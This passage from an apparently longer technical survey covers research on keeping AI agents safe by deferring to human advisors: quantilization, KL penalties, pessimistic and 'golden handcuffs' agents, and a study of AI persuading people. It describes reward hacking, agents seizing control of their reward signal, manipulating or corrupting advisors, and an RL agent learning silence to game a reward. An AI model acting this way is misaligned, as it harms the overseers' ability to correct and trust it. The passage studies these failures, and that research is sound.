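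The two versions of the experiment resemble Everitt and colleagues' distinction between observed and true reward, with the evaluator in place of the faulty sensor. The evaluators also erred in both directions, and both kinds of error would matter to a delegating agent. An advisor who accepts a wrong plan may cause the catastrophe. If a bad explanation makes the advisor hesitate over a right plan, the agent is slowed down, and a persistent refusal would count as evidence against the plan.

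Still, evaluators in such a study only judge finished work, whereas an advisor in Kosoy's sense has to choose actions. Someone who approves a faulty program might have written a correct one. The study shows that supervisors miss errors and that training on their approval can teach a model to exploit this, but it does not estimate how often a real advisor would enter a corrupt state.

The most recent large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared how far AI and very good human persuaders can change people's minds. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement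 again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead.

The human persuaders were chosen for their skill, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. Some were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and averaged eight hours of paid research. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place.

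| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No person in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

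The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 51 words at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

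This result bears on Kosoy's diary, because an agent that wrote only as much as its advisor would, and only as fast, might lose the advantage that comes from volume. But the slower AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, so limiting length and speed would not make the cheap-talk assumption true.

The last experiment measured real donations to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective at raising them as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

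These participants were members of the public talking about politics or charity, with no particular duty to resist persuasion. Changing one's mind after hearing new facts can be sensible, so the size of the shift doesn't measure how many people the AI misled. The debaters were coached to persuade, and it is not known whether similar coaching could teach an advisor to resist. Knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only modestly, from 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little to 5.4 among those who knew more.

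The study makes it hard to assume that the advisor's policy stays fixed whatever the agent writes. Fifteen minutes of text changed the minds of nearly half of the AI's opponents on a policy question. A trained advisor judging a dangerous plan might be far harder to persuade. But Kosoy's condition would hold only if the advisor could never be persuaded into a fatal mistake, or if the agent avoided every message that could cause one.

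## From 2018: staying close to an advisor who sometimes errs

Kosoy's guarantees against corruption keep the agent out of corrupt states. In 2019, a reader who had summarized her work questioned how much this achieves. The reader thought an AI was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about an AI that did so on purpose. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as products of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel, for example, doesn't know that this leads to a corrupt state. She explained malign hypotheses the same way. Such a hypothesis predicts everything correctly until some crucial moment, then makes false predictions that would lead the agent to take a fatal action. At that moment the agent's hypotheses conflict on something important, so the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice counts as evidence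 against the malign hypothesis.

The reader still didn't see much progress if the agent is safe only because it never explores anywhere it could hack its rewards. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a corrupt state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards, and the reader agreed that it shouldn't. Kosoy then conceded that her model was extremely simplified, because real corruption comes in degrees and an advisor avoids most of it, but not all, and not every time. (Her 2017 treatment of partial corruption covered only a simpler setting.) The reader said this was close to the objection. On the difficulty of finding the right hypotheses, Kosoy answered that any AI able to cause or prevent an existential catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of people, so having to model the advisor too doesn't make its task much harder.

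To handle imperfect advisors, she proposed a softer rule, with no sharp line between permitted and forbidden actions. As long as the agent's policy stayed close enough to the advisor's, the agent would rarely fall into traps and would accumulate little corruption. If the advisor had a small error rate, the agent's would be somewhat larger, but the guarantee would still hold.

### Sampling from the advisor's better plans

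Kosoy wanted to build on quantilization, which Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, had proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely the advisor is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q, a chosen fraction. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1 the agent copies the advisor, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer. An action can be a whole plan. Given a thousand equally likely plans for repairing a dam, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick one of the ten best at random.

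The proof that this limits risk takes two lines:

agent's probability of any action ≤ (advisor's probability of that action) / q

agent's probability of any event ≤ (advisor's probability of that event) / q

The first line holds because the agent either drops an action or keeps it and divides its probability by q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The second follows from multiplying the first by each action's chance of leading to the event and adding up the results over all actions. If the advisor causes a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the agent causes one at most one time in ten thousand.

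The bound is tight when the bad action is the one that looks best. Suppose that one time in a thousand, the household robot's advisor steers it into the shower, where the faulty sensor reports the maximum reward. A maximizer would go there every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the shower first and goes there exactly one time in a hundred. Kosoy's original safety check gives no protection if there is any chance that the advisor will steer the robot into the shower.

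Taylor states the result in terms of costs, which can stand for anything the utility function leaves out. MIRI reports that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 10 times the advisor's, and that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. Quantilization may also avoid an old objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result, which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to achieve it. A quantilizer will rarely build one if the advisor almost never would.

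### Limits over many steps

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 makes any single step at most 10 times as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of ten steps 10 billion times as likely.

In April 2018, Kosoy extended quantilization to whole MDPs. The agent knows the reward in each state, but there is also a penalty, never negative, that it can't see. It knows only that the advisor's average penalty would be at most 1. Let Z(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, with the usual discounting. The agent prepares for the worst possible penalty by maximizing

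average reward − η × the largest value of Z_agent(s) / Z_advisor(s)

where η sets how much the penalty matters. The ratio appears because the worst penalty falls entirely on one state. If the penalty is 1/Z_advisor(s) in that state and zero everywhere else, the advisor's average is exactly 1 and the agent's average is the ratio. The logarithm of the largest ratio is called the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and in 2019 Kosoy suggested a similar measure of closeness to the advisor.

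Suppose the robot can move freely between the kitchen, where the sensor correctly reports a reward of 0.9, and the shower, where it reports 1 although the true reward is 0. The advisor spends 0.1 per cent of the time in the shower. Kosoy suggests setting η to the average amount by which the reports overstate the advisor's true reward, which is 0.001 here. If the robot doubled its time in the shower, it would gain 0.0001 in reported reward and lose 0.001 to the penalty, so it does best to spend exactly as much time there as the advisor. Somebody has to estimate how far the sensor errs on average, but the robot doesn't need to know where the sensor fails.

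The best policy of this kind can depend on the current state alone, though it may have to choose actions at random. Kosoy gave an algorithm that approximates it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that the policy can also be computed exactly in polynomial time.

These results assume that the agent already knows the MDP and how the advisor behaves in it. Kosoy planned to have the agent learn them by delegation, which would remove the requirement that the advisor be sane. But the theorem would bound regret relative to the best policy of this restricted kind instead of the optimal one, and the bound would include a term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps. She still described this combination as a goal in the 2019 exchange.

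### The same limit applies to good events

The proof of the 1/q bound applies to any event, including averting a catastrophe. If an advisor averts a catastrophe once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averts it at most once in ten million tries. An even chance of averting it requires a q of at most two in a billion, and near certainty requires a q of about one in a billion. With q at one in a billion, the bound on the probability of a disaster that the advisor causes once in a million tries is 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

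More generally, let g be the advisor's probability of success and b their probability of causing a disaster. An agent that succeeds almost every time needs a q of about g or less, so the best bound on its probability of disaster is about b/g. Quantilization can therefore safely make a rare success reliable only if the advisor's disasters are much rarer still. If engineers produce a workable plan one time in a hundred and a ruinous one time in a million, then q = 0.01 might be enough to find the workable plans, with at most a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin. If the engineers almost never produced a workable plan, their ruinous plans would have to be proportionally rarer to keep the same bound.

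One critic expressed the limit in bits of information. Narrowing the plans to the best hundredth takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits, so the critic described a quantilizer with q = 0.01 as, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer whose whole strategy has to fit into that many bits. The critic called quantilizers a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was not satisfied. The comparison is a good guide to how little a quantilizer can improve on its advisor over a single long project, but it matters less for tasks the advisor can already do fairly often.

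Kosoy's November 2017 theorem has no such cap, so its agent could far outdo its advisor, but the theorem still requires the advisor to be perfectly safe once the danger is over.

### Many small improvements

Kosoy later suggested how an agent could make large improvements through many small ones. She proposed a standard called the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. To test this, one calculates how far the expected outcome falls short of what the user would have achieved in each environment the AI considers possible. The average shortfall must be very small no matter when the experiment ends, and gains in one environment can't make up for losses in another.

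This standard doesn't require a sane advisor, because it takes the user's own prospects as the baseline. An AI that always delegates meets it automatically. To do better, Kosoy imagined a user working on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against malign AI. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail after each future date if they carry on alone. The AI plans a short manoeuvre by quantilizing the user's likely behaviour during it, aiming for the highest reported chance of success at its end, and then plans another.

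The manoeuvres are short because the user's reports can be corrupt. Suppose a user working alone would truly succeed once in a billion tries, but would falsely report success, through manipulation or a hacked keyboard, once in a million. If the AI selected whole projects that end in a report of success, about 999 in 1,000 of those reports would be false. But even a user who expects to fail eventually may have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the next hour. Since Kosoy counts corruption as failure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of corrupting the user in that hour. If the user's prospects seem to have improved by the end of it, the improvement is probably real.

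Repetition also gets around the cap on good events. Suppose a project has 30 stages and the user gets each one right half the time. Working alone, they would complete it about once in a billion tries. An AI that quantilizes each stage with q = 0.5 could get every stage right, while at most doubling the chance of corruption at each stage. But this works only if the user can tell after each stage whether it went well. Kosoy's search for a secret plan doesn't allow this, because the advisor can recognize the right string only when it is complete.

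One reader objected that iterating a quantilizer gives much worse safety bounds, since an AI with better foresight than its user could take a series of innocent-looking steps towards a distant goal. Kosoy explained that the AI in her protocol has no such goal and tries only to improve the user's evaluation at the end of each manoeuvre. The reader accepted this but noted that the protocol then relies heavily on those evaluations. The reader suspected that people misjudge many of the chess moves that both they and the computer rate highly. Kosoy thought that an AI using her method would play far better than its user but not as well as an unconstrained one, and that this might be good enough.

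The protocol also assumes that disaster is not imminent. At the failing dam, the chance of a flood is one in a thousand each hour. With q = 0.01, the AI could therefore guarantee only that the risk of failure was below 10 per cent an hour, which guarantees nothing over a ten-hour repair.

### An imitator that underestimates

A quantilizer needs to know how likely the advisor is to take each action, and in practice it has to learn this by watching. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied how to do this safely in an environment that never resets. Their agent tries only to imitate the advisor rather than improve on it, while asking the advisor less and less often.

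The agent keeps a possibly infinite list of models of the advisor and updates their probabilities whenever the advisor acts. On each step it proceeds as follows.

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the leading ones. A model stays in this group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
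3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the advisor to act.

If one leading model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the advisor with probability 0.2.

If the agent initially gives the true model probability w, the chance that the model ever leaves the leading group is at most α/w. While it stays there, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the advisor would be to take the same action. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the cubed probabilities of asking the advisor have a finite expected sum over all time, so the agent asks less and less often.

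They tried the method on a simulated travel agent, who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help on an average of about 487 steps per run, and no client quit.

Their main theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event the advisor would rarely cause. If the event has probability p when the advisor acts throughout, its probability under the imitator also goes to zero as p does, provided that the true model stays in the leading group and the environment doesn't respond to who is acting. If p is exactly zero, so is the imitator's probability. For positive p, though, the bound shrinks very slowly. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only if p is below about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰⁰. One reason is that if the agent asks with probability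 θ on a step, each action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the advisor, and these factors multiply over the steps. The bound is also a worst case, and the simulated agent did far better than it guarantees.

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The list must include the true advisor, which they consider unrealistic in many settings, and someone has to choose α without knowing w.

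### Staying close to an imitation

Most developers of language models use a less cautious method. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the original model's, averaged over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

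Because KL divergence is an average, a limit on it allows gambles that quantilization does not. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a divergence of at most 1 nat and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 2.7 in a million. Another agent under the same 1-nat limit could raise it to about 9.5 per cent by behaving normally the rest of the time. Kosoy's measure is the largest ratio rather than an average, so limiting it rules this out.

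*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem that arises even if the advisor is perfectly safe. The agent stays close to a learned imitation of the advisor, which can be wrong about what the advisor would never do. Suppose an advisor never presses a certain button, but the imitation presses it 1 per cent of the time. The imitation is excellent by the usual standard, since the advisor's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the advisor, because the agent sometimes presses the button.

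Their main theorem applies to an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the advisor and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any event E that has never happened before, each model of the advisor has a counterpart that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. If the switch adds k bits to the program, the counterpart starts with at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability of the original model. Data from before E can't change this ratio, because the two models make the same predictions until then. Once E happens, the agent can follow the counterpart for the rest of its lifetime while diverging from the imitator by at most about 0.7k nats in total. With k = 20, this is about 14 nats.

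The extra length k has four parts: a small constant, the length of a program for the reward, the length of a program that recognizes E, and a term that depends on the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The last term is hard to interpret, although the theorem leaves some freedom to make it small. More training data helps only as simple events occur, leaving more complex ones as the simplest that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Whether this matters depends on their further assumption that a capable agent would earn near-maximal reward only by dangerous means, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

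The models that switch after E resemble the malign hypotheses from the 2019 exchange. A delegating agent would ask the advisor when its hypotheses disagreed, but an agent with only a KL penalty cannot ask, and it benefits from whichever model permits more reward.

To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral played the student, and also served as the imitation of human writing that the agent had to stay close to. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

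The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Breaking off the conversation used many of the 20 nats, but staying silent afterwards used very few, because Mixtral readily predicts that a simple pattern will continue. The 10-nat agents did this only some of the time. Even so, 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agents were therefore probably further from real people than from the model of them. A second language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' teaching 89 per cent of the time.

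With the same total budget, the proportion of empty replies was as high in longer conversations as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agents, and higher for the 20-nat agents. Once an agent has entered a simple pattern, staying in it adds little divergence, so a low average divergence per token may hide a complete change in behaviour. However, silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing policies are themselves simple. Mixtral and the training were also too weak to test the theorem directly.

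Cohen and colleagues recommend measuring distance from the cautious imitator of 2021 instead. As long as the true model stays in the leading group, that imitator never overestimates the advisor's probability of any action. An agent kept within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the real advisor, and it never takes an action that the advisor would never take. But if every action is too doubtful, the agent has no permitted move and must ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, and the researchers are reluctant to rely on a small collection of models when a catastrophe is possible.

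The budget also has to be small if the advisor is only nearly safe. With a budget of 14 nats, even an agent that knows exactly how the advisor behaves could be certain to make a mistake that the advisor makes one time in a million.

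## From 2020: an agent that never causes a new kind of event before its advisor does

An agent that stays close to its advisor inherits the advisor's limits and mistakes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead proposed an agent that maximizes reward, and proved a guarantee that holds whether or not the advisor is safe. With high probability, the agent will not be the first to cause a given kind of event, such as a flood in the town below a dam. So if the advisor never floods the town, the agent almost certainly won't either, but the guarantee stops covering floods once the advisor has caused one.

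Concluding that the agent is safe therefore still requires assuming that the advisor never causes the catastrophe, but the assumption now concerns one kind of event at a time. An advisor who sometimes spills chemicals and permanently poisons a field would not count as sane in Kosoy's sense, so her theorem would guarantee nothing. Cohen and Hutter's agent might learn to spill chemicals from such an advisor, but it still wouldn't flood the town before the advisor did.

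### An agent that learns everything has to try everything

The agent needs an advisor because exploring alone is eventually fatal, even for an agent with modest aims. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from wherever the agent is. As with the episodic definition of regret, an agent already in a trap meets this standard.

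Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if an agent meets even this standard, then with probability 1 every event it could cause either eventually happens or becomes permanently impossible for it to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, because a real-world machine that can no longer destroy itself has lost most of its abilities.

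The proof uses a hypothetical second environment. Suppose the agent would pull a certain lever three times and then never again. The second environment is identical to the real one, except that a fourth pull would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the fourth pull, so it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both. In the second, it passes up permanent maximum reward at every step, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever a fourth time and, by the same argument, a fifth, and so on without end.

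The argument applies to any sequence of actions that a program could generate, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these sequences has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, an agent that keeps trying it forever is certain to be destroyed. The proof assumes only that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, and the known asymptotically optimal agents explore this way even without this assumption.

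As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out, and that he might be missing a great deal by not trying.

An agent can avoid this result by settling for less. AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and maximizes expected reward by its own beliefs, may eventually stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, if it ever gives any reward at all. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance the second action will never give a reward should try it at the beginning. But if the action still gives nothing on step 100, the probability that it never will is about 99 per cent, and another try would lose more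 reward than it can be expected to gain. Such an agent may avoid some traps because it stops exploring, but it may also miss a good strategy that its advisor could have shown it.

Cohen and colleagues therefore built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to its advisor. Mentee asks the advisor to act more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and otherwise maximizes expected reward. Its probability of asking goes to zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the advisor. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with sources of reward and traps, which, once entered, gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but wandered at random among the other squares. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked on about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more than its advisor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until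 they fell into traps.

However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts alone, it may generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap, and Cohen and colleagues offer no guarantee against this.

### Planning for the worst of the plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter make the agent cautious when it acts alone. The agent keeps a possibly infinite list of models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. On each step it takes the most probable models, just enough for their probabilities to add up to more than a threshold β, and judges each policy by the model where it does worst. It then follows the policy with the best worst case.

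Suppose the agent at the dam has three models, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A new repair method is worth 0.9 under the first two models and 0 under the third, where it destroys the dam. The usual method is worth 0.6 under all three. With β at 0.90, the agent needs to include only the first two models, so it chooses the new method. With β at 0.96, it has to include the third too, so it chooses the usual method.

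This rule discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it could easily miss good strategies that the advisor knows. To decide whether to ask the advisor to act, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the advisor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value that advisor would achieve in that world. The agent asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the agent's value is 0.6, the advisor's is 0.8 and the random amount is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent asks with a probability of 10 per cent. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

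Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its advisor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. The environment's behaviour may depend on the whole history, so it doesn't have to be an MDP. The theorem requires that the true world and the advisor's true policy be on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It gives no rate, so the agent could take any length of time to catch up.

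The comparison with the advisor also restarts at each step from whatever state the agent has reached, so the performance guarantee can't rule out catastrophes. The agent's safety depends entirely on the guarantee that it won't cause a new kind of event before the advisor does.

### Why the agent does not go first

For a given kind of event E, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

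1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true world. To explain c, Cohen and Hutter construct a double of the true world, which is identical until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The constant c is the double's initial probability divided by w.

If E is a flood, the two worlds predict the same observations until the first flood, so no evidence before then can change the ratio between their probabilities. The true world's probability is also unlikely to fall far. For instance, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1 per cent. The double therefore keeps some minimum probability, and if β is close enough to 1, it always remains among the models the agent considers. Flooding the town is worth 0 in the double, so its worst-case value is 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case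 to flooding the town, and if there is no such policy, it asks the advisor.

The required pessimism can be extreme. With w at 0.01 and c at 0.001, keeping the risk that the agent goes first below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be one in ten million. The agent could first watch the advisor act for a long time, which would normally raise w, the true world's probability, before the guarantee had to apply. If w rose to 0.5, 1 − β could be five in a million.

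The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter's list contains every world that a program could simulate within certain limits on time and memory, so it contains a double for every event that a program could recognize within similar limits. The agent's caution depends on models that behave normally until something new happens, although such models were a threat to safety in the 2024 work on staying close to an imitation.

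One such event is the agent taking an action that the advisor would never take. If a program can recognize these actions quickly enough, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take one. The household robot would stay out of the shower as long as its advisor never went in, whatever its faulty sensor might report there.

Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism would stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal, though their argument is informal. Suppose people type in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent may consider one model in which its reward is whatever number somebody types and another in which its reward is how satisfied the people are. An agent that maximizes expected reward might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would judge the takeover by the second, which predicts little reward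 because the takeover would not satisfy the people.

### Going second can still be dangerous

The guarantee concerns only who causes an event first. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1. An observer watches the choices and at first thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or slightly biased towards heads. Call it event E if the observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased. If the advisor made every choice, the probability of E would be at most about 1 per cent. With the agent in charge, E is certain to happen eventually.

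The theorem applies to this event too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Both results can hold only if the agent's choices bring the observer close to certainty and the advisor then usually makes the choice that convinces the observer. So an advisor who would almost never cause an event when acting alone may still cause it when acting after the agent. To conclude that the agent is safe, we must assume that the advisor avoids the catastrophe in every situation where the agent might hand over control.

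### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee from a simpler design. Most of the time, its agent chooses actions as AIXI does, but it starts with different beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. If L is 999, every real reward falls in the top thousandth of the range the agent considers possible.

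The agent learns from experience to expect rewards between 0 and 1 in familiar conditions, but it can't rule out that something new will bring a reward of −L forever. It has very little to gain from a new scheme and might lose a great deal, so it has a reason to avoid new schemes.

On each step, the procedure is as follows.

1. If an advisor is in the middle of a turn lasting several steps, the advisor continues.
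2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from any policy. If this is −1 or less, an advisor acts on this step.
3. With a small probability, the agent instead picks one advisor at random and gives them a longer turn.
4. If neither condition brings in an advisor, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The random turns let the agent learn about good strategies that it would never try alone. On step t, a random turn begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts (ln t)/(6α) steps, where α is the discount rate. The turns become rarer over time. They also become longer, because a strategy may take a long time to produce good results.

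With this schedule, the agent needs a lot of its advisors' time at first. If α is 0.01, each turn lasts about 230 steps by the millionth step, and advisors are in control about 70 per cent of the time. Their share falls to about 26 per cent by the billionth step and about 4 per cent by the trillionth.

The fixed trigger in the second rule adds a limited number of further handovers. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of steps on which the agent's predicted value is −1 or less is at most

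(L/α) × ln(1/w)

over its whole infinite life, where w is again the initial probability of the true world. The proof depends on discounting. An agent may take longer than any computable function allows to become confident that its rewards will never be negative, but it can become confident about the near future much sooner, and the near future is most of what it cares about.

### Recognizing a new situation

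Ebtekar and Cohen use a general measure of novelty called stopping complexity, so neither the agent nor its designers need a list of dangerous situations. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment.

A program that halts the first time the water reaches the top of the dam can be fairly short, so that moment has a low stopping complexity and counts as novel. An uneventful afternoon in the agent's tenth year usually has a higher stopping complexity, because no event marks it and a program that halts then has to count to some large, arbitrary number of steps. But a short program can count to a round number, so with a large enough L, the agent may hand over to an advisor on step 1,000,000 even if nothing has happened.

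Few moments can be very novel. A program made of random bits has some probability of halting at each moment of a given history, and these probabilities add up to less than 1. Fewer than a thousand moments in any history can therefore have a halting probability of one in a thousand or more. Every moment that a program of k bits can pick out has a halting probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ.

These halting programs affect the agent because its initial beliefs cover every computable world, with simpler worlds more probable. Some of these worlds combine ordinary rules with a halting program, and give a reward of −L forever once the program halts. When a moment is novel, the agent has to give a noticeable probability to worlds in which this has just happened. With L at 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough to trigger a handover, since even if every other world gave the maximum reward, the expected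 value would be

0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−999) = −1

The agent evaluates its possible actions in the same way. An action that would create a sufficiently novel moment has an expected value of −1 or less. The agent acts alone only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

For any event E that a program can recognize, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

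L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own policy never causes E until one of the advisors has caused it. The constant C is the same for every event, but they don't calculate its value. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this result leaves no probability of failure, and the required L doesn't depend on how probable the agent initially considered the true world.

A larger L also protects against some mistakes by the advisors. If L is a thousand times the minimum for E, the agent can't cause E until it has happened at least 36 times, and an advisor must have caused any of those occurrences that resulted from somebody's action. This protection may be necessary for a harmful event that people can recover from, since an advisor could cause it once by accident. It doesn't help if an advisor causes an irreversible catastrophe, because even one occurrence is too many.

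### The price of each extra bit

Ruling out a more complicated event requires a larger L, which weakens the guarantee of good performance. Each extra bit in K(E) doubles the L required.

To measure performance, Ebtekar and Cohen calculate on each step how much more value the best advisor would obtain from there than the agent will. They count this shortfall as 0 if the agent does at least as well, and consider only advisors whom the agent picks with some minimum probability. They then square the shortfalls and add them up over T steps. The expected total is at most the sum of five terms, one of which is

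6(L + 1)²T^(2/3)

For a fixed L, all five terms grow more slowly than T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. But real values lie between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed T, however badly the agent behaves. The theorem therefore says nothing useful until this term is smaller than T, which requires

T^(1/3) > 6(L + 1)², or T > 216(L + 1)⁶

Doubling L multiplies this minimum by about 2⁶, so each extra bit needed to recognize an event makes the wait about 64 times as long. The table shows examples. Its last column gives the limit on handovers from the fixed trigger when α is 0.01 and the true world takes 100 bits to describe.

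| K(E) + C | Required L | Performance bound needs T above | Expected safety handovers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ steps | 7 million |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 2.9 × 10³⁸ steps | 7 billion |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ steps | 7 trillion |

Another of the five terms grows as L²T^(2/3), and for this 100-bit world it raises the minimum T by a further factor of about 100,000, even with only one advisor. Twenty bits is about as much information as four random letters. A program to recognize a flooded town from camera images might need thousands of bits. With 1,000 bits, L would have to be about 10³⁰¹ and T more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰.

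These figures describe when the theorem becomes informative, and the agent could match its advisors much sooner. It may also be possible to prevent a complicated event by preventing a simpler one that must come first. If the agent could flood the town only by sending a certain command to the sluice gates, and no advisor had ever sent it, a much smaller L might be enough. But this protection would end as soon as an advisor sent the command for a harmless reason such as routine maintenance.

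### An agent that hands over in an emergency

The guarantee rules out good new events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if an outcome requires more skill than any advisor has, the agent won't achieve it either, provided that a short enough program can recognize it. At the failing dam, a repair technique that no engineer has ever used could be ruled out even if it would save the town. The agent can still improve on its advisors by using familiar actions better.

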